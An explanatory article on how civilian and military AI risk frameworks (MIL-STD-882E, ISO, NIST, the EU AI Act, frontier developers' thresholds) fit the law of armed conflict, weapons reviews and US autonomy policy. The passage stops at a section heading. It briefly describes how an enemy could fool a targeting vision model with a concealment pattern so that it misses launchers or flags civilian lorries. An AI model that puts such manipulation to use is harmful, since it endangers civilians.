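# AI risk management frameworks and the lawful design and use of military AI

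## What risk management does and what the law of war requires

A risk management framework is a repeatable procedure for finding, measuring, reducing and accepting risks over a system's life. Armed forces use such frameworks to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is good enough to buy, field and keep in use. In United States defence, the term also refers to an older cybersecurity approval process. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds the same forces. It consists of treaties and customary rules on how parties may fight a war, and it applies whether or not anyone has done a risk assessment.

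A tool might scan drone video and draw a box around any vehicle that could be a military target. An analyst would review each box, and an officer would decide what to do about it. A risk manager would want to know how often the tool boxes a farmer's lorry, how often it misses a missile launcher, and whether either error rate rises at dusk or over a city missing from the training footage. They would also want to know who has accepted the remaining errors.

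A military lawyer would also want the error figures, but mostly to help establish whether the force may lawfully attack the vehicle in this box at this moment, what else the officer could do to check, and who is standing near it. A tool with an excellent score can leave all of these questions open, because the score is an average over thousands of vehicles and the lawyer is asking about a particular one.

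### The risk management cycle

Risk managers begin by setting the context. For the video tool, they write down who will use it, over what terrain, against which kinds of vehicle, and how long an analyst will have for each alert. They also set a risk tolerance, the amount of risk the organisation will accept in pursuit of a goal. Then they look for hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm, such as a camera angle missing from the training data or an analyst who has stopped looking closely after seeing two hundred correct boxes in a row.

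For each hazard, the team estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, using evidence from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It then treats the risk by redesigning the software, restricting where crews may use it, training the analysts or dropping the project. A named person must accept or refuse the remaining risk, called the residual risk. After fielding, the team keeps monitoring because the terrain, the enemy and the software all change, and it repeats the process when its earlier assumptions no longer hold.

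Military engineers have long worked this way. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* is the United States standard for system safety, and its drafters added techniques for software as well as hardware. Its approach, according to ANSI's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a catalogue entry from the American National Standards Institute, is to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest, from design through to disposal. Engineers give each hazard a severity category from 1 to 4 and a probability level from A to F, then read the risk level off a grid:

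| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

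A hazard coded 3D, meaning marginal severity and remote probability, is rated medium risk. A hazard that could kill someone is classed as catastrophic, and its risk is rated medium or higher until engineers eliminate the hazard. Programmes need formal approval to use their own definitions or grid. Since 2007, department policy has required someone to accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it, and a separate instruction specifies who has that authority.

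The grid is only as reliable as the probability entered into it. Where engineers have no failure rates, the standard lets them choose a level from verbal descriptions, which is reasonable for a new type of hinge but less so for a vision model used over an unfamiliar city. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on the department's use of the matrix, proposes tracing harm to unsafe control actions, such as an analyst confirming a box without checking a second camera, and replacing probability with a measure of how well the safeguards work. That measure is easier to estimate, but it does not give the frequency of the harm, which a lawyer may also need.

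A deeper mismatch is that system safety deals with mishaps, such as brakes that fail or a missile that leaves its rail early, whereas a strike on a truck is deliberate. The officer who orders the strike may foresee that bystanders will die even if every component works perfectly. Managing the software's hazards, however thoroughly, does not settle whether the officer may lawfully order it.

### Four kinds of military AI

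How much of this matters depends on what the software does. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes AI as already part of intelligence gathering, surveillance, targeting and logistics in militaries worldwide. Four kinds of military AI are worth distinguishing.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Because the definition depends on what a weapon does, it covers some devices that contain no AI. Weapons that meet it include landmines, the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles when they run in automatic mode,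 and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until their sensors match a target. In every case the user sets a generalised target profile and does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where.

A *decision-support system*, such as the video tool, informs or recommends a military decision that a person then makes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) discusses two that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, and Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Human analysts vet the output and officers make the final decision. The ICRC's position paper does not cover decision-support systems, so its conclusions about autonomous weapons do not automatically apply to them, even where the underlying software is much the same.

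*General-purpose models and agents* have no fixed task. The same language model can summarise a maintenance manual and rank possible targets, and an agent built on it can search databases or send instructions without a person approving each step. This makes such systems difficult to assess, because risk managers want a stated context and lawyers want an expected use, while general-purpose models appeal to buyers who don't want to settle on one. The Department of Defense set up a task force on generative AI in 2023.

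*Administrative tools* handle work such as logistics, information management and training. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) lists these uses alongside weapons and command systems in its briefing on military AI. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts raises ordinary questions about security and reliability, but it moves into a different legal category if an intelligence unit uses its forecasts to choose which depots to bomb.

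### The duties that govern an attack

The main treaty here is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Many of its rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a civilian lorry that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front qualifies only while they are using it. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike such lorries could easily strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

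More accuracy will not remove this difficulty for the video tool. The software can become very good at recognising a make of truck, but the legal question depends on what the truck is doing.

A person's status can change even faster than a truck's. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or when wounds leave them helpless. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Their movements may look alike to a sensor.

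Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

When doubt remains, Additional Protocol I presumes civilian status for persons under Article 50(1) and, under Article 52(3), for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The ICRC also describes a more general test for cases of doubt, which is whether the attacker has sufficient indicators to warrant an attack in the particular situation. Neither test sets a numerical threshold. A developer who sets the tool to show every vehicle above 80 per cent confidence has made an engineering choice about what the analyst sees, and the officer still has to resolve the doubt about the vehicle.

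*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)). The judgment depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee when deciding. Expected harm includes indirect harm, such as the effects on a hospital when a strike cuts its power, and the anticipated military advantage must be more than speculative.

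Article 57 requires *precautions*. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off or pause the attack once it is clear that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. The ICRC adds that a safety feature in the weapon does not by itself fulfil the duty, and that choosing a fast autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a check that a slower weapon would have allowed. For the video tool, this means that if a second drone is available to look at the truck from the other side, a high confidence score is a poor reason not to send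 it.

*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) draws on a Stockholm workshop of 27 legal experts and on proposals that states had submitted in international talks. It found broad agreement that existing law does not prohibit people from using autonomous functions to inform or support the judgments these duties require, and that such reliance has limits, but no agreement on where the limits lie. The ICRC takes a strict position, holding that the definitions of combatant and military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It is also campaigning for a new treaty on autonomous weapons and concedes that states interpret the existing rules differently, so its positions are best read as a serious interpretation of the law, not as settled law.

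### Who answers for an unlawful strike

*State responsibility* is the broadest form of liability. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and it may owe compensation for violations. If soldiers use AI in an unlawful attack, the state is responsible even if a contractor wrote the software or a commercial company trained the model.

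Individual criminal responsibility is narrower. Article 85 of the Protocol treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach when the attacker acts wilfully, and an officer who honestly trusted a bad recommendation may not have acted wilfully. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, Articles 86 and 87 make superiors answerable if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were committing or about to commit a breach, and they failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. The doctrine presupposes a human subordinate, so the case against a commander whose software fails would usually rest on the commander's own decision to use the tool where they did, with the warnings they had. Test reports and accepted-risk memos could matter a great deal in such a case because they show what the commander had been told.

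States also have a *duty to investigate*. Article 146 of the Fourth Geneva Convention obliges states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them before a court, and Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. When an AI tool is involved, this depends on records such as logs. If nobody kept the video frame, the model version and the confidence score that the analyst saw, an investigator may be unable to tell a software error from a reckless decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that AI creates new accountability problems, partly through its technical design and partly through the licences, contracts and private companies behind it. The organisation wants states to develop common good practice on testing, auditing and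 post-action review.

Human rights law and domestic law apply alongside these rules. Human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict, when it still governs the use of force in law enforcement, though lawyers dispute how it fits with the law of armed conflict. Buchan gives the example of mass surveillance of a crowded city. The law of armed conflict permits this as a way of gathering information, but it may still interfere with civilians' right to privacy. Domestic law includes each country's criminal, privacy and procurement rules.

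### The weapons review

The duties above mostly bind people who are planning or carrying out an attack, but a weapons review comes earlier. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the state to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

The treaty prescribes no procedure for legal reviews. The standard guidance is Lawand (2006), *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare*, which the ICRC published after comments from government experts in ten countries. Lawand recommends that whoever is studying, developing or buying a weapon submit it for review at the earliest stage, and in any case before the state signs a production or purchase contract. A state that buys a weapon off the shelf must do its own review and cannot rely on the vendor's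 or another government's view of the weapon's legality.

The video tool has no warhead but may still need a review, because Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. The treaty does not define "means", but Buchan adopts a definition that includes equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. Under that definition, Lavender, Gospel and the video tool need review because all three help people find targets, but navigation software does not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Under that narrower scope, software needs review only if it is an integral element of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would count a targeting sensor installed in a missile as part of the missile. A program on a separate screen in an operations room might not be reviewed, even if its boxes lead to more strikes than the sensor does.

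Lawand lists the evidence a reviewer needs, including a full technical description, the intended targets, the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and its effects on health and the environment. The reviewer should also be able to order further tests. With machine learning, good test results may not be enough. Buchan points out that a system might separate combatants from civilians very reliably in trials without anyone being able to explain why, so its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". The ICRC goes further and regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. Bruun and colleagues report that states still dispute whether unpredictability can be a ground for prohibition, since so much depends on the setting.

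Once reviewers have the evidence, they check whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as with poison or blinding lasers. If none does, they check it against the general rules, including the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Lawand adds the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Buchan, however, argues that reviewers need not test weapons against the clause separately and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules.

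Throughout, the reviewer judges the weapon in its *normal or expected use*. A state need not foresee every abuse, since almost any weapon can be turned on civilians, but it must assess honestly how its own forces will use the weapon. If the operating procedure gives an analyst thirty seconds per box, the reviewer must assess the system on that basis rather than assume five minutes of careful study.

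A reviewer need not simply approve or reject a weapon. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the conditions in which it is accurate. Lawand would write such limits into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, or have the reviewer require changes to the weapon before approving it. If the weapon is unlawful outright, its development or purchase should stop.

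Lawand calls for a new legal review when a modification alters a weapon's function, or when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. This is hard to apply to software, because a developer may retrain a model every few weeks. The ICRC requires a new review whenever machine learning changes how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, including while in service. Buchan thinks continuous review goes beyond what Article 36 demands and would look for a material change. Rewriting a defensive cyber tool so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to reviews of cyber weapons for guidance, since those weapons also change after fielding. For the video tool, Buchan's test seems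 workable only if someone measures performance after each retraining, because a new version can have the same function but make different mistakes.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are parties to Additional Protocol I, including the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Compliance appears to be low. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct weapons reviews. Many governments keep their reviews secret, so outsiders have little means of judging how rigorous they are. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both conduct reviews. The United States set up its system in 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted, and treats reviews as a matter of its own policy. It has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

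The ICRC argues that a duty to review weapons also arises from Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, under which states must respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. Buchan accepts this but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36. It would require states to check a weapon before fielding it, and only against the law of armed conflict, while Article 36 review starts at the study stage and covers all the international law that binds the state.

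### What a commander can and cannot accept

Suppose the video tool sometimes freezes in heavy rain. Risk management works as intended if engineers reduce the problem and assign the remaining risk to a cell in the matrix, and a senior official signs to accept it. Now suppose the tool cannot tell military lorries from civilian ones at all over a certain city, and the plan is to strike whatever it flags with no other check. That would be an indiscriminate attack, which no official has the authority to approve. A signature accepting the "residual risk" would mainly be evidence of who knew about the tool's failure.

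The law does not require zero error, though. An officer who took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed the truck was carrying ammunition has not necessarily broken the law if it was actually carrying flour. No treaty specifies what error rate is compatible with lawful use.

The rules on proportionality and precautions are the closest to risk management, because both require people to judge expected harm before it happens. A test report showing that the tool makes twice as many mistakes after dark is directly relevant to the harm an officer should expect from a night strike, and to which further checks are feasible. But the officer must weigh that harm against the concrete military advantage of the particular attack. The officer cannot count the value of the programme or the number of lives the tool may save over its service life, and care taken in other attacks does not make an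 excessive strike lawful.

Buchan calls the weapons review an effective "risk management tool", meaning that it protects states from being held responsible for violations and soldiers from prosecution. It can do that, but the risk Buchan describes is the state's legal exposure. The law of armed conflict is concerned with the people near a target, who have no say in whether the residual risk is accepted.

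## General AI risk frameworks and their limits in defence, 2018–2026

Officials who wanted an AI risk procedure for armed forces could borrow from plenty of civilian material. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Department of Defense, proposed a procedure for the department in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They drew on general risk standards, information-security guides, safety rules for machinery and medical devices, and the department's own *MIL-STD-882E*. They report that AI developers often ignore this literature, that much of it does not address risks other than direct physical injury, and that it is unclear how to fit it all into how the department develops and buys systems.

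The main civilian frameworks follow three designs. The international standards bodies and the United States government describe a process for managing risk, the European Union sorts AI systems by use, and the companies that build the most capable models set capability thresholds. An armed force that borrows from these frameworks has to adapt them because they were designed for civilian purposes.

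### The ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current version of ISO 31000, its general guide to risk management, in 2018. The guide is meant for any organisation and any kind of risk, and it sets out essentially the same cycle that the video tool's managers followed. An organisation that follows it also keeps records and consults the people concerned throughout.

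ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so what counts as a risk depends on the objectives chosen. If a brigade's only stated objective is to destroy missile launchers, a bystander's death would not count as a risk. It would count if the brigade also made protecting civilians an objective, but following ISO 31000 does not guarantee that it will.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, applies the older risk management guide ISO 31000 to AI. It follows that guide's structure, adds sources of risk particular to AI, such as poor training data and opaque models, and shows where they arise in a system's life cycle. Both documents are guidance, so an organisation cannot be certified as conforming to either.

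ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements against which an outside auditor can certify an organisation's AI management system. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and societies. It must also audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Certification shows a buyer that a contractor has a procedure for noticing errors, but it does not cover the product, so a certified contractor can still deliver a video tool that confuses farm lorries with military ones.

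### The NIST framework

In the United States, the usual starting point is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 act. The framework is voluntary and not specific to any sector. NIST also publishes an older cybersecurity process called the Risk Management Framework.

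NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. It does not say how to combine the two, so users have no equivalent of the grid in *MIL-STD-882E* unless they build one.

The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability, meaning that the system does its intended job consistently
- safety
- security and resilience
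- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability, meaning that people can find out how the system works and make sense of its output
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It expects these characteristics to conflict, for example when the most accurate model is also the hardest to interpret. Analysis can measure such a trade-off, but NIST leaves the choice to people who know the setting.

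The core of NIST's framework has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as a documented limit or a tested safeguard. Organisations may select from the list, which NIST does not intend as a checklist.

*Govern* covers policies, roles and the organisation's attitude to risk. Under subcategory 1.1, the organisation makes sure that legal and regulatory requirements are "understood, managed, and documented". A force could include distinction and proportionality among these requirements. But the word "managed" fits a prohibition poorly, and a reader could take the ban on indiscriminate attacks to be just another compliance item.

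The *Map* function establishes the context. Subcategory 2.2 calls for a record of the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output. For the video tool, that record would state that the training footage contains no snow and that analysts have thirty seconds per box. By the end of this function, the organisation should know enough to decide initially whether to go ahead, including whether it needs AI for the job at all.

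The *Measure* function produces the evidence. Subcategory 2.3 calls for the organisation to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. This is hard for a hospital, and much harder for a force preparing for a future war against an enemy whose equipment it has seen only in photographs. NIST acknowledges that laboratory measurements may differ from those in real settings. It also asks for a human baseline where AI replaces or assists human judgment, but concedes that one is difficult to construct because people and machines perform tasks differently. Without a baseline, a five per cent error rate for the video tool is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often tired analysts make the same mistake unaided.

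Under *Manage*, the organisation acts on the evidence and can mitigate, avoid, accept or transfer a risk. Subcategory 2.4 calls for working mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to override or switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Transferring risk has limited value for a military user because the state remains responsible for an unlawful strike, even if the ministry can make a contractor pay for faulty software.

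NIST's AI Risk Management Framework prescribes no risk tolerance and notes only that legal requirements can influence it. Two armies could therefore apply the framework faithfully to the same video tool, and one could field it while the other scrapped it. This flexibility is a large part of why the framework is so easy to adopt, but it also means that outsiders learn very little about how much danger a force accepts from its claim to follow the framework. The framework also came without evidence that using it makes systems safer, because NIST left evaluation of its effectiveness to future work.

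### The generative AI profile and the unfinished revision

A *profile* applies the four functions to a particular setting or technology. NIST released one for generative AI on 26 July 2024, covering twelve risks. They include confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, weaknesses inherited from suppliers' components, and "human-AI configuration", which covers problems such as people relying too heavily on a model's output. An intelligence cell that uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages faces several of these risks. The profile's suggested actions are useful in that setting, but it sets no standard for how reliable a summary must be before an officer may base a strike on it.

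NIST has not yet replaced version 1.0 of its framework. The project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes a revision in progress, and the agency plans a formal review by 2028. Some of the revision is political, because the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Removing them would affect a whole category under Govern, which concerns the diversity of the teams making risk decisions, but would not address the framework's military gaps.

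In April 2026, the NIST concept note *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a further profile for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that an order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term for AI. NIST now uses the term too, but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September, still lists the framework under its old name.

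### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding law and takes the decision about tolerance partly out of the user's hands. It sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for:

- *Prohibited practices* include social scoring and building facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet.
- *High-risk systems* include safety components in certain regulated products and systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, policing, border control and critical infrastructure.
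- *Systems with transparency duties* include chatbots, whose users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and software that makes deepfakes.
- *Everything else* carries few or no new obligations.

Most of the Act's detailed duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. They must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and logging, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Under Article 9, their risk management measures must leave only residual risk that is judged acceptable. This process is much like ISO's or NIST's, but the law requires these providers to follow it. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, must meet these duties however much unfairness it is willing to tolerate.

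Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company is involved. The legislators explained in recital 24 of the preamble that national security remains the responsibility of member states, and that they considered public international law a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This division is defensible, but the law of armed conflict, which governs attacks and requires a weapons review, has no equivalent of the Act's detailed rules on data quality, logging and documentation.

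Recital 24 addresses several cases in which the word "exclusively" matters for dual-use systems. If a company sells the video tool to both an army and a border police force, the tool falls under the Act because one of its purposes is civilian, and the company must meet the obligations that apply to that purpose. The army's own use remains outside the Act. If the company built the tool only for the army, and the army later lends it to a rescue service to look for flood victims, the Act applies to the rescue work, and whoever uses the tool there must ensure that it complies. If an army buys civilian traffic-monitoring software and uses it to find targets, that use is outside the Act, even if the army modifies the software.

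An army may therefore benefit indirectly from the EU AI Act. A dual-use product comes with the documentation and logging that its supplier had to provide for civilian customers, while a purpose-built targeting system comes only with what the ministry put in the contract. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and a company that sells a language model on the European market must follow them even if one of its customers is a defence ministry.

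### Frontier developers' capability thresholds

The companies that build the most capable models have written a different kind of framework. They test a model for dangerous capabilities and strengthen safeguards if a result exceeds a set threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

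The procedure ends in a decision about residual risk, as in system safety. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leaders can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Everyone involved works for or governs the company that wants to release the model.

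OpenAI first designated a model Critical under its safety framework in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had already reported in August that the framework was being rewritten and that Astra's new monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

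In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to describe how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026). The company explains in it that the two frameworks overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the newer framework defines it as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The April 2025 framework set a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

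These companies list broadly similar harms. OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered those areas along with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. None of these thresholds concerns conduct in war, such as whether a model can distinguish a combatant from a civilian or how it behaves when ranking targets. California's law goes further by excluding lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

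The harm thresholds do not match the law of armed conflict either. An air strike that kills twelve bystanders falls below every figure above, yet the attacker must still show that those deaths were not excessive for that particular attack. The thresholds also apply to models that are too capable, whereas the video tool may not be capable enough. A mediocre vision model would pass all of these tests and could still be disastrous when used over a crowded road. Suppliers restrict some military uses in separate usage policies.

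### The three designs compared

| | Process standards | Tiers by use | Thresholds by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST framework | EU AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks |
| What triggers action | The organisation's own decision to adopt the standard | The system's intended use | A model's results in capability tests |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The organisation | Legislators, then the provider within their limits | The developer |
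| Main use for an armed force | A structure for its own procedure | Documentation for dual-use products | Warning of dangerous general capabilities |
| Main weakness for an armed force | A permissive user can comply | Purely military systems are outside it | Success in a military task is not what it measures |

Process standards are the easiest for a ministry to adopt because they leave the difficult choices to it. Classifying risk by use is closer to how a military lawyer thinks, since the same software can be harmless in a warehouse and dangerous in a targeting cell. This works less well for a general-purpose model that can quickly move between the two. Capability thresholds handle that case better because the developer can test the model before anyone has chosen a use. A ministry buying a language model could reasonably want all three kinds of information, and would still have to establish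 for itself whether the model performs the intended task well.

### What the frameworks leave out for armed forces

Civilian frameworks account for attackers. NIST's idea of a secure system covers poisoned training data, stolen models and inputs designed to fool the software. In November 2026, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, open for comment until 18 December. The harder problem for a force is that an enemy can make a rare error common. Suppose the video tool misses one launcher in a thousand during trials, and every miss involves a certain pattern of tarpaulin. In peacetime the risk looks small. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put that tarpaulin on every launcher, and the trial result is then almost useless for predicting the error rate in the field. The enemy could also make the tool mistake lorries for launchers, which would put civilians in danger.

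Kapusta and colleagues treat hostile manipulation as an external cause of risk to include in the ordinary assessment. They also describe how separate security and safety assessments can miss it. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group asks whether a doctored sensor feed could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. A single assessment would help, though someone would still have to estimate how clever the enemy will be.

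A more basic difficulty is that weapons are meant to cause harm. NIST adopts a definition under which a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment, so a missile that works properly would be unsafe. NIST also advises organisations to halt development and deployment when severe harms are occurring, until they can manage the risks. Applied literally, this advice would require them to withdraw a weapon after its first successful use. OpenAI's Critical threshold raises the same problem, because the company treats the ability to break into well-protected systems without supervision as a hazard, while a military cyber unit could require it.

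Kapusta and colleagues avoid the problem by defining harm as an "undesirable impact" on people, property, the environment, society or the mission. Destroying an enemy tank then does not count as harm. But someone has to decide which impacts are undesirable, and the definition puts mission failure on the same list as injury to people. A force that adopts it would need to state separately that civilian deaths count as harm even when the commander foresaw them and the mission succeeded. Otherwise its risk register could omit the deaths that proportionality concerns.

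Secrecy weakens the evidence on which these procedures depend. NIST suggests estimating impacts from public incident reports, feedback from outsiders and experience with similar systems. Armed forces classify much of this information, so one force may never hear of another's near miss with the same model. They have good reason to do so, since publishing a targeting tool's blind spots would help the enemy. But some secrecy is compatible with outside scrutiny. The EU AI Act requires police and border agencies to register certain high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which regulators can see. A defence ministry could give inspectors with security clearance similar access to its own systems.

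The people most at risk are often neither citizens of the state using the system nor customers of its supplier. NIST counts people who never interact with a system among those it affects, and under its framework organisations create ways for affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and tell them about incidents and errors. But a driver whose lorry is marked on an analyst's screen will not know about it, and an appeal after a strike can do little to remedy the harm. NIST also lets each organisation decide, according to its own risk tolerance, how far to consult affected communities in its assessments, so a force that readily accepts danger to foreign civilians has less reason to consult them.

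## How the United States built AI rules for its forces, 2012–2025

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, on 21 November 2012, ten years before NIST published its AI framework. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had published a report calling for a ban on such weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. The department amended it in May 2017 and reissued it in January 2023.

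A directive is an internal order that binds the Defense Department's staff and the armed services. The department can rewrite it without legislation, although Congress now requires the Secretary of Defense to report any change within 30 days. The later rules on military AI cover different systems and put different officials in charge, so one piece of software can fall under several of them or almost none.

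### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, which the directive calls *operator-supervised*.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The category also includes missiles that lock on after launch, provided that the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets.

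Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on what a "specific target group" is, and the 2012 directive left people confused about the term. The 2023 text limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after three missile launchers parked beside a bridge, but autonomous if the operator sends it into a valley to find any launcher of that model. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text.

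The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines or unexploded ordnance. The 2023 text also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in similar terms, but its definition includes landmines. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

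The video tool described earlier falls outside the directive if it runs on a separate screen in an operations room. If engineers build it into an armed drone's targeting system, it becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon and must meet the directive's design and testing rules.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

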